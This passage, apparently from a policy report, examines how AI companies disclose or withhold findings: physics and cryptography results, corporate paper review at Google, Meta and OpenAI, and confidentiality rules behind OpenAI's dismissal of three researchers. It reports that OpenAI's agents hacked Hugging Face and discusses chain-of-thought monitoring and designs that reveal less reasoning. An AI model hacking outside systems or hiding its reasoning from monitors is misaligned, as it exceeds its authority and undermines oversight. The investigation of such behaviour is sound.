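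Other researchers accepted part of OpenAI's approach. Konstantin Kogler of the Institute for Advanced Study welcomed three results instead of hundreds, but saw no reason to show them to a few famous scientists first. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, suggested releasing the proof and appointing an expert group at the same time. That would still have provided the experts' explanations without excluding anyone.

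The experts in the physics group said they had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. They released the material about a month after the announcement, citing the controversy over their decision. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit puts the manuscript at 1,147 pages and accuses OpenAI of misleading publicity. OpenAI had described one part as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles and forces, but Woit points out that the construction has no Higgs field, which is essential to that theory. He is a hostile critic, and the group's own assessments of this part are incomplete, but nobody outside the group could test or answer his objection while the manuscript was secret.

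OpenAI announced its claim to the press while experts were still checking the proof, so it received publicity before its critics could examine the proof themselves. Checking a proof before release protects readers from errors, but OpenAI could have kept the claim private too until the experts had finished.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied "We do. Of course." when an interviewer asked whether the company had more unpublished breakthroughs. He also said that it "should not be sitting on a major fundamental science discovery", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz*.

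OpenAI immediately published the result that carried a possible security risk, its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. By 30 November, researchers had used the disproof to devise slightly faster theoretical attacks on structured lattices, a type of mathematics used in new encryption standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mentions these attacks in a footnote. To identify the risk in October, a reviewer would have needed to foresee that a general result about computation would be applied to cryptography within five weeks.

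### Anthropic's lattice papers

Anthropic released its results on lattices on 30 November 2026. Its unreleased models had found a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind lattice-based encryption, which governments and companies are adopting because they expect future quantum computers to break older methods.

Anthropic sent the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and shared them with the US government. It then published four papers, and on the same day the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel that included some of those cryptographers, published its assessment. The panel agreed that the attack did not threaten the standards in use. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the weakest version of those standards.

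The attack matters because the computation it needs grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. For a fixed number of components, it is roughly *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each component. But the standards increase security by adding components while keeping *n* at 256, so the improvement appears only in designs that nobody uses. The panel expected others to improve the attack and could not say whether an improved version would matter in practice.

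The two weeks gave experts time to prepare an independent judgement, but rumours spread before they could publish it. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about a forthcoming breakthrough on the Friday before publication, although he said it would not endanger deployed systems. On Sunday an Anthropic engineer linked to the panel's website, which increased speculation. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, reassured the public that major cryptocurrencies were safe. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left that reassurance to people like him. Even a short embargo can alarm people if they know a secret exists but not which systems it affects. Anthropic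 could have reduced the alarm by naming the unaffected systems early, though this would have revealed part of the result.

### The weaknesses that companies did not publish

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affected "the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, which does not rule out a narrower or later threat. Their joint statement appeared on the NSA's website.

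In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI corrected some readers who had connected the announcement to Anthropic's lattice papers. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, the methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

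The companies did not name the affected systems in the statement or say whether both had found the same weakness. They also withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They gave no date or condition for publishing the rest. They dated the discoveries only to "recent months", so outsiders can't calculate how long the companies kept them private before the announcement.

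The government's technical advice does not fill these gaps. On 2 December the NSA also told operators of national security systems to remove several encryption methods. But according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, the agency did not say that anyone had broken or weakened those methods, none of which had been approved for such systems. Its advisory used stronger language than the joint statement, calling the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. The wording may differ because the advisory also covers quantum computers and addresses operators of especially sensitive systems.

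The official documents call for a move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the move in a separate statement, as Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

This resembles coordinated disclosure without the deadline. Defenders can act without knowing the method because they can replace the old cryptography as a whole. Withholding the method therefore hurts them less than it would if each had to design a repair. But they have to trust the companies and the agencies about how urgent the replacement is. The outside panel's published assessment covered only the lattice results. In it, the panel asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much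 effort they had spent. Answers about the unpublished weaknesses would help cryptographers judge what else is at risk, but could also help an attacker decide where to search.

Attackers learned from the announcement that mathematical weaknesses exist and that AI models helped find them. Saying nothing would have avoided this, but few organisations would hurry an expensive change without a reason.

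### How long secrecy lasts

The history of cryptography suggests that a secret can last for years if few people are able to find it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a system equivalent to RSA in 1973. RSA's three inventors reached it independently in 1977, so GCHQ's lead was about four years. GCHQ admitted its earlier discovery only in 1997. IBM's designers knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for breaking ciphers, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published it in 1990, about sixteen years later.

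Flaws in software can stay hidden for years as well. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 attacks that used flaws unknown to the software's maker. The flaws remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders found about 5.7% of them in a given year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20%. Both rates come from a period when people did most of the searching.

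AI may shorten these periods considerably. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, a secret has a 97% chance of lasting seven months and a 79% chance of lasting four years. If AI made rediscovery ten times as frequent, the chances would fall to about 71% and 10%. Seven months is about the time Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed for their own migration, while the US government's deadlines for its most important systems are in 2030 and 2031. The calculation is rough, because the tenfold increase is only an assumption and mathematical weaknesses may behave differently from software faults.

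Researchers at both companies found weaknesses within a few months. If they found the same ones, that would be strong evidence that a third group could find them soon. If they found different ones, that would suggest such weaknesses are more common than cryptographers thought. The physics results also suggest that other groups could make the same discoveries. According to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, two mathematicians working in public also claimed to have proved that four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory exists, the subject of OpenAI's first proof, though their proof ran to tens of thousands of unchecked pages.

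Someone may also leak a secret before anyone rediscovers it. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to approved researchers. Someone posted them online about a week later. Meta's vetting could not prevent this, because any recipient could share the file with everyone. Thieves may also target the developer. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details about the company's technology. A weakness in cryptography is easier to leak than a model's weights, since a short explanation might be enough.

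Staff who change jobs remember which approaches worked, even if their contracts forbid them to take documents. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals usually learned how a new product or process worked within about a year. Employees, suppliers and customers passed on information, and rivals also took products apart. AI companies hire heavily from one another, so general insights may spread in less than a year, although exact settings and code should be harder to carry away.

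Even without a leak, outsiders eventually get models strong enough to repeat the discovery. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best models with public weights had lagged the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, using a combined index of many tests. Both estimates predate the models of 2026, and average performance may hide a larger gap in cryptography. They also measure the lag from a closed model's release, but Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries with unreleased models. An outsider would need a model as capable as the unreleased one, enough computing power and knowledge of what to ask for. The safeguards the companies are adding to their own models would not stop an outsider who used a model with public weights, because anyone who holds a model's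 weights can remove its safeguards.

Publishing a method for breaking encryption can do harm even after the vulnerable cryptography has been replaced, because the replacement does not protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied and stored. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they have the means. Publishing the method in 2028 could therefore expose a message from 2026, even if every system had switched to the new standards by then.

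## How AI companies review their own researchers' papers

Anthropic and OpenAI decided at company level how much to reveal about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. An ordinary paper by a company researcher usually goes through a more routine check. The researcher works for the people who make the decision, so the review is mandatory in practice even if some of it is advisory. Outsiders know about the process mainly from leaked messages and former staff. None of the five companies discussed here appears to publish its full rules for approving or refusing papers.

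### How a paper moves through Google

Google's process is the best documented. Reuters described part of it from internal webpages and interviews, in a story that appeared as Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). A letter by Google employees, which VentureBeat (2020) reported, adds several steps. Together they give roughly this sequence for 2020:

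1. Authors who want to study a sensitive topic consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before they start.
2. A specialist in the subject and the author's manager read the draft.
3. The draft enters an approval process called PubApprove. Google's standard review looks for problems such as disclosure of trade secrets.
4. Reviewers ask for changes, and the authors revise the paper or argue. One paper took more than 100 emails.
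5. Google approves the paper. A senior manager can still ask for changes or order the authors to withdraw it.

An author who disagrees with the final decision can try to persuade the same managers, ask colleagues for support or leave the company. The process has no equivalent of the appeal committee in the NSA's cryptography scheme, where outsiders held most of the votes.

Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, later required several approvals before publication, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Requiring several approvals can make a process much stricter even if no single reviewer is strict. For example, if three managers each independently approve 90% of papers, about 73% pass all three.

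### The "sensitive topics" review

Google added the consultation on sensitive topics in June 2020, according to three employees. The topics included bias in Google's own services, analysis of faces and emotions, and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Dozens of others included China, the oil industry, insurance, home security and self-driving cars. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. The list covers subjects that could embarrass Google or get it into trouble with a government, and is not the one a reviewer worried about misuse would have chosen. Several of the subjects are businesses in which Google or its parent company competes.

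Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. The clearest case involved a study of recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google products. A draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version said instead that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". Reuters compared the two texts, which is stronger evidence of the change than a former employee's recollection.

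In another paper, authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to, according to one unnamed source.

The paper that took more than 100 emails showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A draft explained how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After the review, the authors removed the legal discussion and Google published the rest. Other developers could still learn of the weakness and look for it in their own models, but people whose data might leak, and the regulators responsible for protecting them, lost the explanation of the legal risks. A company lawyer might reasonably worry that a plaintiff would quote the discussion in court, but removing it for that reason protects the company from liability without helping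 users.

Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, told Reuters that if Google stopped researchers from publishing for reasons unrelated to high-quality peer review, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. Earlier that month, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had said the company was improving its review because "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome".

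### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru led the ethics team with Mitchell. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the harms of large language models, including racial bias. Google was already using such a model in its search engine (Fortune, 2020).

According to the employees' letter, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and a subject expert approved the paper in September, and nearly 30 colleagues assessed it. The paper entered the internal process on 7 October and cleared it the next day, Vice reported. In November, managers told the authors to retract the paper or take their names off it. According to the letter, Google's leaders gave no written feedback.

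According to Fortune, Dean explained that the paper fell below Google's standard and left out too many relevant studies, such as those on reducing the harms it described. He also said that teams had to allow two weeks for review. Gebru's supporters answered with figures from Google's own approvals, in which most reviews happened just before the deadline and 41% after it. If those figures are right, many authors broke the two-week rule, and managers could have invoked it against almost any paper they disliked. The figures do not show whether Dean's scientific objection was sincere.

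Google's stated reason was that the paper left out research, a problem an author can fix by adding the research. Removing Google employees' names, as Google demanded, would have left the omissions in place and removed only the paper's connection with Google. This suggests that reputation mattered, although a company may also have an honest reason not to put its name to work it considers poor. This account of Google's demand comes from Gebru's side.

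Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google refused them. Dean said she had offered to resign if Google did not meet them. Gebru said she had asked to discuss a last working day after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she returned, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). She regards this as a dismissal. By 7 December, 1,600 Google employees and more than 2,600 outside supporters had signed a letter of protest.

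The dispute also involved an email Gebru had sent to colleagues about accountability and diversity at Google, which appears alongside Dean's email in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Her departure is therefore weaker evidence about paper review than the order to withdraw the paper, which both sides confirm. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

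Despite the order, the conference published the paper in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. By then, the dispute had given it far more readers than a technical paper usually gets, much as Bostrom's account of clumsy suppression would predict.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

The restrictions the Financial Times reported in April 2025 had a more commercial purpose. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said would protect DeepMind's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on strategic subjects could wait up to six months. The company refused papers that contained sensitive information about its Gemini models or compared Gemini unfavourably with competitors, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

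Competition is a plausible reason for the embargo because Google's openness has helped a rival before. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," a current researcher told the Financial Times, as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Companies ordinarily protect trade secrets that valuable. But protecting trade secrets does not explain why a company would withhold a comparison that its own model lost, since rivals can test Gemini themselves.

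The blocked research most directly relevant to safety concerned OpenAI's weaknesses. Sherwood News described the work, which was reportedly a paper about ChatGPT. According to ITdaily, Google DeepMind blocked such work in some cases to avoid appearing "hostile". If that was the reason, the concern was with relations between companies. A reviewer who feared that attackers would use the paper could have warned OpenAI privately and published after a fix. Google DeepMind researchers had done this in 2023, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days' notice of their attack on ChatGPT. The company therefore had no general ban on such papers then, and it may have none now. Everything known about the blocked paper comes from unnamed people, and without its text outsiders cannot judge how useful it would have been to attackers or to OpenAI's users.

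DeepMind replied that it still shares a great deal of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. This confirms the direction of the change but not the individual refusals. ITdaily dates the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google AI lab, after which product teams had better access to resources than research teams.

One researcher called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and some left because of it. Partnership on AI had anticipated this problem with the example of a young scientist who avoids employers with a review process. Any restriction on publishing gives ambitious researchers a reason to go elsewhere, whatever its purpose, so a company that delayed only dangerous papers would lose the same people.

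Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, objected on behalf of people outside DeepMind. She doubted that the company would now release a project as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily as it did then. Her firm builds AI tools for science and benefits from open research, so she has an interest too. Her prediction concerns capability research, where a delay may also slow people who would misuse the result.

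### Google's public policies and the 2026 move

Google DeepMind says on its *Responsibility & Safety* page that its Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates "research, projects and collaborations" against the company's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president, co-chair the council. The page does not explain how an author gets a paper approved, how long approval takes or what happens after a refusal.

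Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes how the council reviews models. A separate team helps developers write a risk assessment for a model. The council, a rotating group of senior leaders, then recommends whether to continue developing or releasing the model, and on what conditions. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a "Launch Review" forum that approves the release of models. These procedures cover what customers can use, so a model could pass all of them while a paper about its faults stayed unpublished.

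In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move about 90 people who assess AI risks from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether models can help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September and reported fears inside the company that the move would make the team less independent.

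Team members also worried about losing contact with the people who build Gemini, because they might then not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The company said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models and products.

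According to a Russian report, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), King, who leads the team, said that it would keep its size, computing resources and access to DeepMind. She also said that publishing research externally would remain important and that the company would support it. Her public assurance carries some weight, but it gives the researchers no right to publish a particular finding. Under the 2020 rules, authors on sensitive topics had to consult policy staff, whereas this team would report to the division that lobbies governments for Google. A study showing that Gemini harms some of its users would now come from that division.

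### Meta's FAIR laboratory

Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) had a reputation for openness. In October 2025, The Information reported that Meta had begun to require an additional review of FAIR's research before publication, citing two people familiar with the matter. Six people said some staff saw the new step as a restriction on their freedom. Yann LeCun, who co-founded the laboratory in 2013, was so bothered by the changes that he told colleagues in September he might resign as its chief scientist, according to two of the people.

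Competition is again the likely motive. Meta had been pressing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help other companies. A Meta spokesperson said that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", as heise online's *FAIR* reported. That may be true, but a company can add a review, delay papers and discourage researchers from writing them without refusing any. The reports name no blocked paper, so they are evidence of a stricter procedure and unhappy researchers, but not yet evidence that findings were lost.

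### OpenAI's economic research

The most public dispute at OpenAI concerned research on jobs and the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025. According to people WIRED interviewed, he wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarised the reporting, noted that at least one other member of the team also left. Unnamed insiders and outside experts said OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses and preferred findings like its report that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

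OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. This does not fully answer the complaint, because a team can grow and still be unable to publish its least welcome results.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, offered a fuller defence in an internal message. He did not think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects, but wrote that because it puts AI into the world as well as studying it, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could be read as a promise to act on a problem when announcing it, which is reasonable to ask of a company. It could also justify withholding any bad result until the company had an answer to it. When the problem is a software flaw, the delay can end once the company has a patch.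 OpenAI has no such fix for unemployment, and workers and governments could use a warning long before anyone has a remedy.

Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2018 report that proposed pre-publication review for AI, was OpenAI's head of policy research until October 2024. When he left, he said he was finding it difficult to publish on every subject he cared about. Because he spoke under his own name, his statement is the strongest evidence of a restriction at OpenAI, but it is vague about the topics and who objected. In the remarks eWeek quotes, neither he nor Cunningham identified a finished paper that the company had blocked.

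eWeek contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns that AI could automate much office work. But a chief executive needs nobody's approval to voice an opinion, so his warnings do not show whether an Anthropic economist could publish a result he disliked.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's known position, which Wasil and colleagues reported, is that it is reluctant to speed up AI progress by publishing capability research. Of the motives in this field, this is the closest to the original purpose of pre-publication review. Withholding this research also keeps valuable methods from competitors, and an outsider can't separate the two effects. The preference doesn't settle hard cases, such as interpretability work that might help to build stronger models, or establish who decides or how a researcher can appeal.

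Microsoft launched the ethics review that Luccioni and colleagues mentioned, but its best-documented decision to withhold material was in the protein-design study. That paper states what is missing and how scientists can apply for it. By contrast, readers of a 2020 Google paper could not tell that a paragraph about privacy law had been removed.

### Sorting the cases by motive and evidence

| Case | Reported action | Motive it fits best | Evidence |
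|---|---|---|---|
| Google, recommendation systems (2020) | Positive tone requested, product names removed | Reputation | Internal messages, draft and published text |
| Google, Translate (2020) | Reference to errors softened | Reputation | One unnamed source and the published text |
| Google, leaking training data (2020) | Legal risks removed | Legal liability and reputation | Unnamed source and internal messages |
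| Google, Gebru's paper (2020) | Order to withdraw it or remove names | Disputed: quality or reputation | Named people on both sides, leaked emails |
| Google DeepMind, strategic papers (2025) | Delay of up to six months | Competition | Unnamed staff; company confirms a change of policy |
| Google DeepMind, unfavourable comparisons (2025) | Refusal | Reputation | Unnamed staff |
| Google DeepMind, rival's weaknesses (2025) | Refusal | Relations with a rival, possibly danger | Unnamed staff |
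| Meta, FAIR (2025) | Additional review | Competition | Unnamed staff; company denies preventing publication |
| OpenAI, economic research (2025) | Caution about negative findings | Reputation | Named departures, mostly through unnamed sources; company denies it |
| Microsoft, protein design (2025) | Some data and code restricted | Danger | The published paper |

In the table, danger is the clear motive only in Microsoft's case, which the researchers announced themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed that they had withheld cryptographic weaknesses. A company that withholds something to protect the public has a reason to say so, and its staff have little reason to complain to a journalist. When a company is protecting its image, the public usually finds out only if someone leaks. The table can't show how often companies refuse papers because they are dangerous, or how common other motives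 are, because refusals that staff considered reasonable may be neither announced nor leaked.

Companies defend these reviews mainly as a way to protect trade secrets and users. Protecting trade secrets can justify an embargo on a new training method, and protecting users can justify delaying publication of an attack until someone has fixed the weakness, but neither justifies asking researchers for a positive tone.

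### Effects on safety research

If Google DeepMind delays a paper on a better way to train models, even for commercial reasons, careless developers and criminals get the method later, which some safety researchers would welcome. But the company can still use the method itself, so the delay holds back everyone's capabilities except its own.

If a company refuses to publish an employee's paper about faults in its own models, perhaps nobody else can write it, because outsiders can't see the training data, unreleased versions and usage records that employees can examine. A refusal also discourages future research, because colleagues learn which subjects lead to long email exchanges with reviewers and choose others. This is more likely when researchers must consult reviewers before starting a project, as Google's sensitive-topics rules required. Early review helps identify dangerous projects,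 but it also lets a public relations team discourage an awkward study before it has produced any results.

Counts of safety papers by company and year might reveal such an effect, but the available figures are hard to compare. Dean said in December 2020 that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year, among more than 1,000 projects. Google's 2026 report lists at least seven publications from 2025 on safety and reliability, including a framework for testing how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. These are selected highlights rather than a total, so they aren't evidence that the number has fallen from 200, but they do show that Google still publishes work on dangerous capabilities.

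Even a complete count of published papers could be misleading. If a company approves 90 of the 100 safety papers its researchers submit one year and 120 of 200 the next, publications rise by a third while the approval rate falls from 90% to 60%. An embargo also distorts the count. If a laboratory that finishes ten papers a month starts delaying each one by six months, it publishes 60 in the first year instead of 120, then returns to 120 a year even though every paper is still late.

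Outsiders could measure the effect of review only if they knew how many papers on each subject researchers submitted, and how many of those the company changed, delayed or refused. A company could release these totals without revealing any paper's contents. Google's employees worked out in 2020 that 41% of reviews came after the deadline, so at least one company has kept records of this kind.

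## Confidentiality rules for current staff and outside evaluators

A company's review of papers applies to work already drafted. Companies control what employees reveal mainly through confidentiality agreements, which cover conversations and messages as well as papers. The same is true for outside evaluators, some of whom now have desks and laptops inside AI companies.

### How companies bind people with inside access

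Company policies fill in the details of a confidentiality agreement, such as who may see a document, which outsiders staff may talk to and which channels they may use. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes OpenAI on its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". An employee can break a rule on access by opening a file, even if she never repeats what was in it.

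Companies also limit what their own staff can see. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and closed it to its own researchers. Closing a model to researchers limits what they can leak, but it also stops them from studying the model's faults.

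The usual sanction for a breach is dismissal. An American employer can generally dismiss someone without proving the breach in court or giving a written reason, although whistleblower laws and OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy protect some reports of danger.

Outside evaluators have similar rules for their staff. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, sorts information into six confidentiality levels, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that saying they don't have access to a model can also reveal information, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination.

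METR's staff must also use only public information when they comment on an AI company. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. But outside official communications, METR asks them not to claim that no company is close to some capability, because listeners might think the claim is based on inside knowledge.

Companies have some reason to worry about leaks from evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR called both incidents near-misses and believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

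### The OpenAI dismissals

The best-documented use of these rules against current staff is OpenAI's dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reconstructs the events.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of what the model is trying to do. In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni sent colleagues at OpenAI a link to it, and by August he and others there had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior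 executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version with company secrets removed.

OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face hack, and METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation, says he messaged Greenblatt on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically. People inside OpenAI disagreed about the investigation's scope. Mia Glaese, a vice-president, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak says he warned that METR would not get enough access.

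On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks, the company began investigating the leak. Its security team questioned several people, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

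All three say they received no written explanation. The table combines their accounts with OpenAI's comments, as reported by the Journal, Financial Express and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations; disappearing messages | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and never shared company secrets | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the only reason |
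| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; unsanctioned channels | He believed he was following company policy, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake | The access itself was not the problem |

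The three posted an open letter to OpenAI's board and its safety bodies. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had not dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and not to use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with outside groups. Greenblatt also denied leaking confidential material to The Information.

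On 9 October OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. The company told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

Both sides agree that a leak investigation took place, that staff used Signal, that Wang opened an executive's email and that OpenAI dismissed all three. They disagree about whether any confidential information reached an outsider without permission, and about why OpenAI acted. OpenAI can't describe a leaked secret without repeating it, but it could tell each of the three which rule they broke, when and through which channel without revealing anything. They say it did not.

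All the evidence about colleagues' reactions comes from the three. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Nobody has published a survey or a count of abandoned contacts. Still, an employee who can't tell which conversation led to a dismissal has reason to avoid similar conversations, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds.

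### A rule that would have settled Balesni's case

Balesni says he had permission to discuss a particular subject with a particular person. He removed the secrets himself. He and his former colleagues say he checked with his managers along the way, but they do not say that anyone read and approved the final text. If nobody did, he was his own reviewer, and an investigator could later disagree with him about what counted as secret.

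OpenAI could have avoided this with a short pre-publication review. An official from outside the project would read the exact text, approve it for a named recipient and channel, and keep a copy. To resolve any later dispute about the document, the two sides would only need to compare the approved copy with what Balesni sent. Neither side has said that this document was the reason for his dismissal, so the review might not have saved his job, but it would have removed one possible ground for dismissing him.

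Requiring an official to approve each message would not have worked for Korbak, whose job involved constant contact with investigators. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI's offices, so a two-day wait for approval of a single message would have taken up a third of the visit. For such work, a company would do better to approve the people, the subjects and a messaging system that keeps records, then let staff talk freely within those limits.

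### What evaluators could publish before September 2026

Outside evaluators usually accept limits on what they can publish in exchange for access. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. METR said this was not true of any other report on its website. A legal team could have checked for secrets without the communications team, whose main job is to protect the company's reputation.

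In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence that METR would publish, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR states at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers don't learn how much the companies removed.

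METR and Redwood used the same kind of statement in their August report on the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could redact any other non-public information. Wijk and colleagues tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to describe each cut, and kept the right to say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they could not describe.

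The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but the company allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other passages, marking them with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. Readers can still learn from a paraphrase what an agent was planning, but they can't check whether the investigators interpreted the original fairly.

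The agreed scope probably mattered more than these cuts. The team answered seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. It did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI had investigated the hack. OpenAI therefore had no findings on these subjects to redact.

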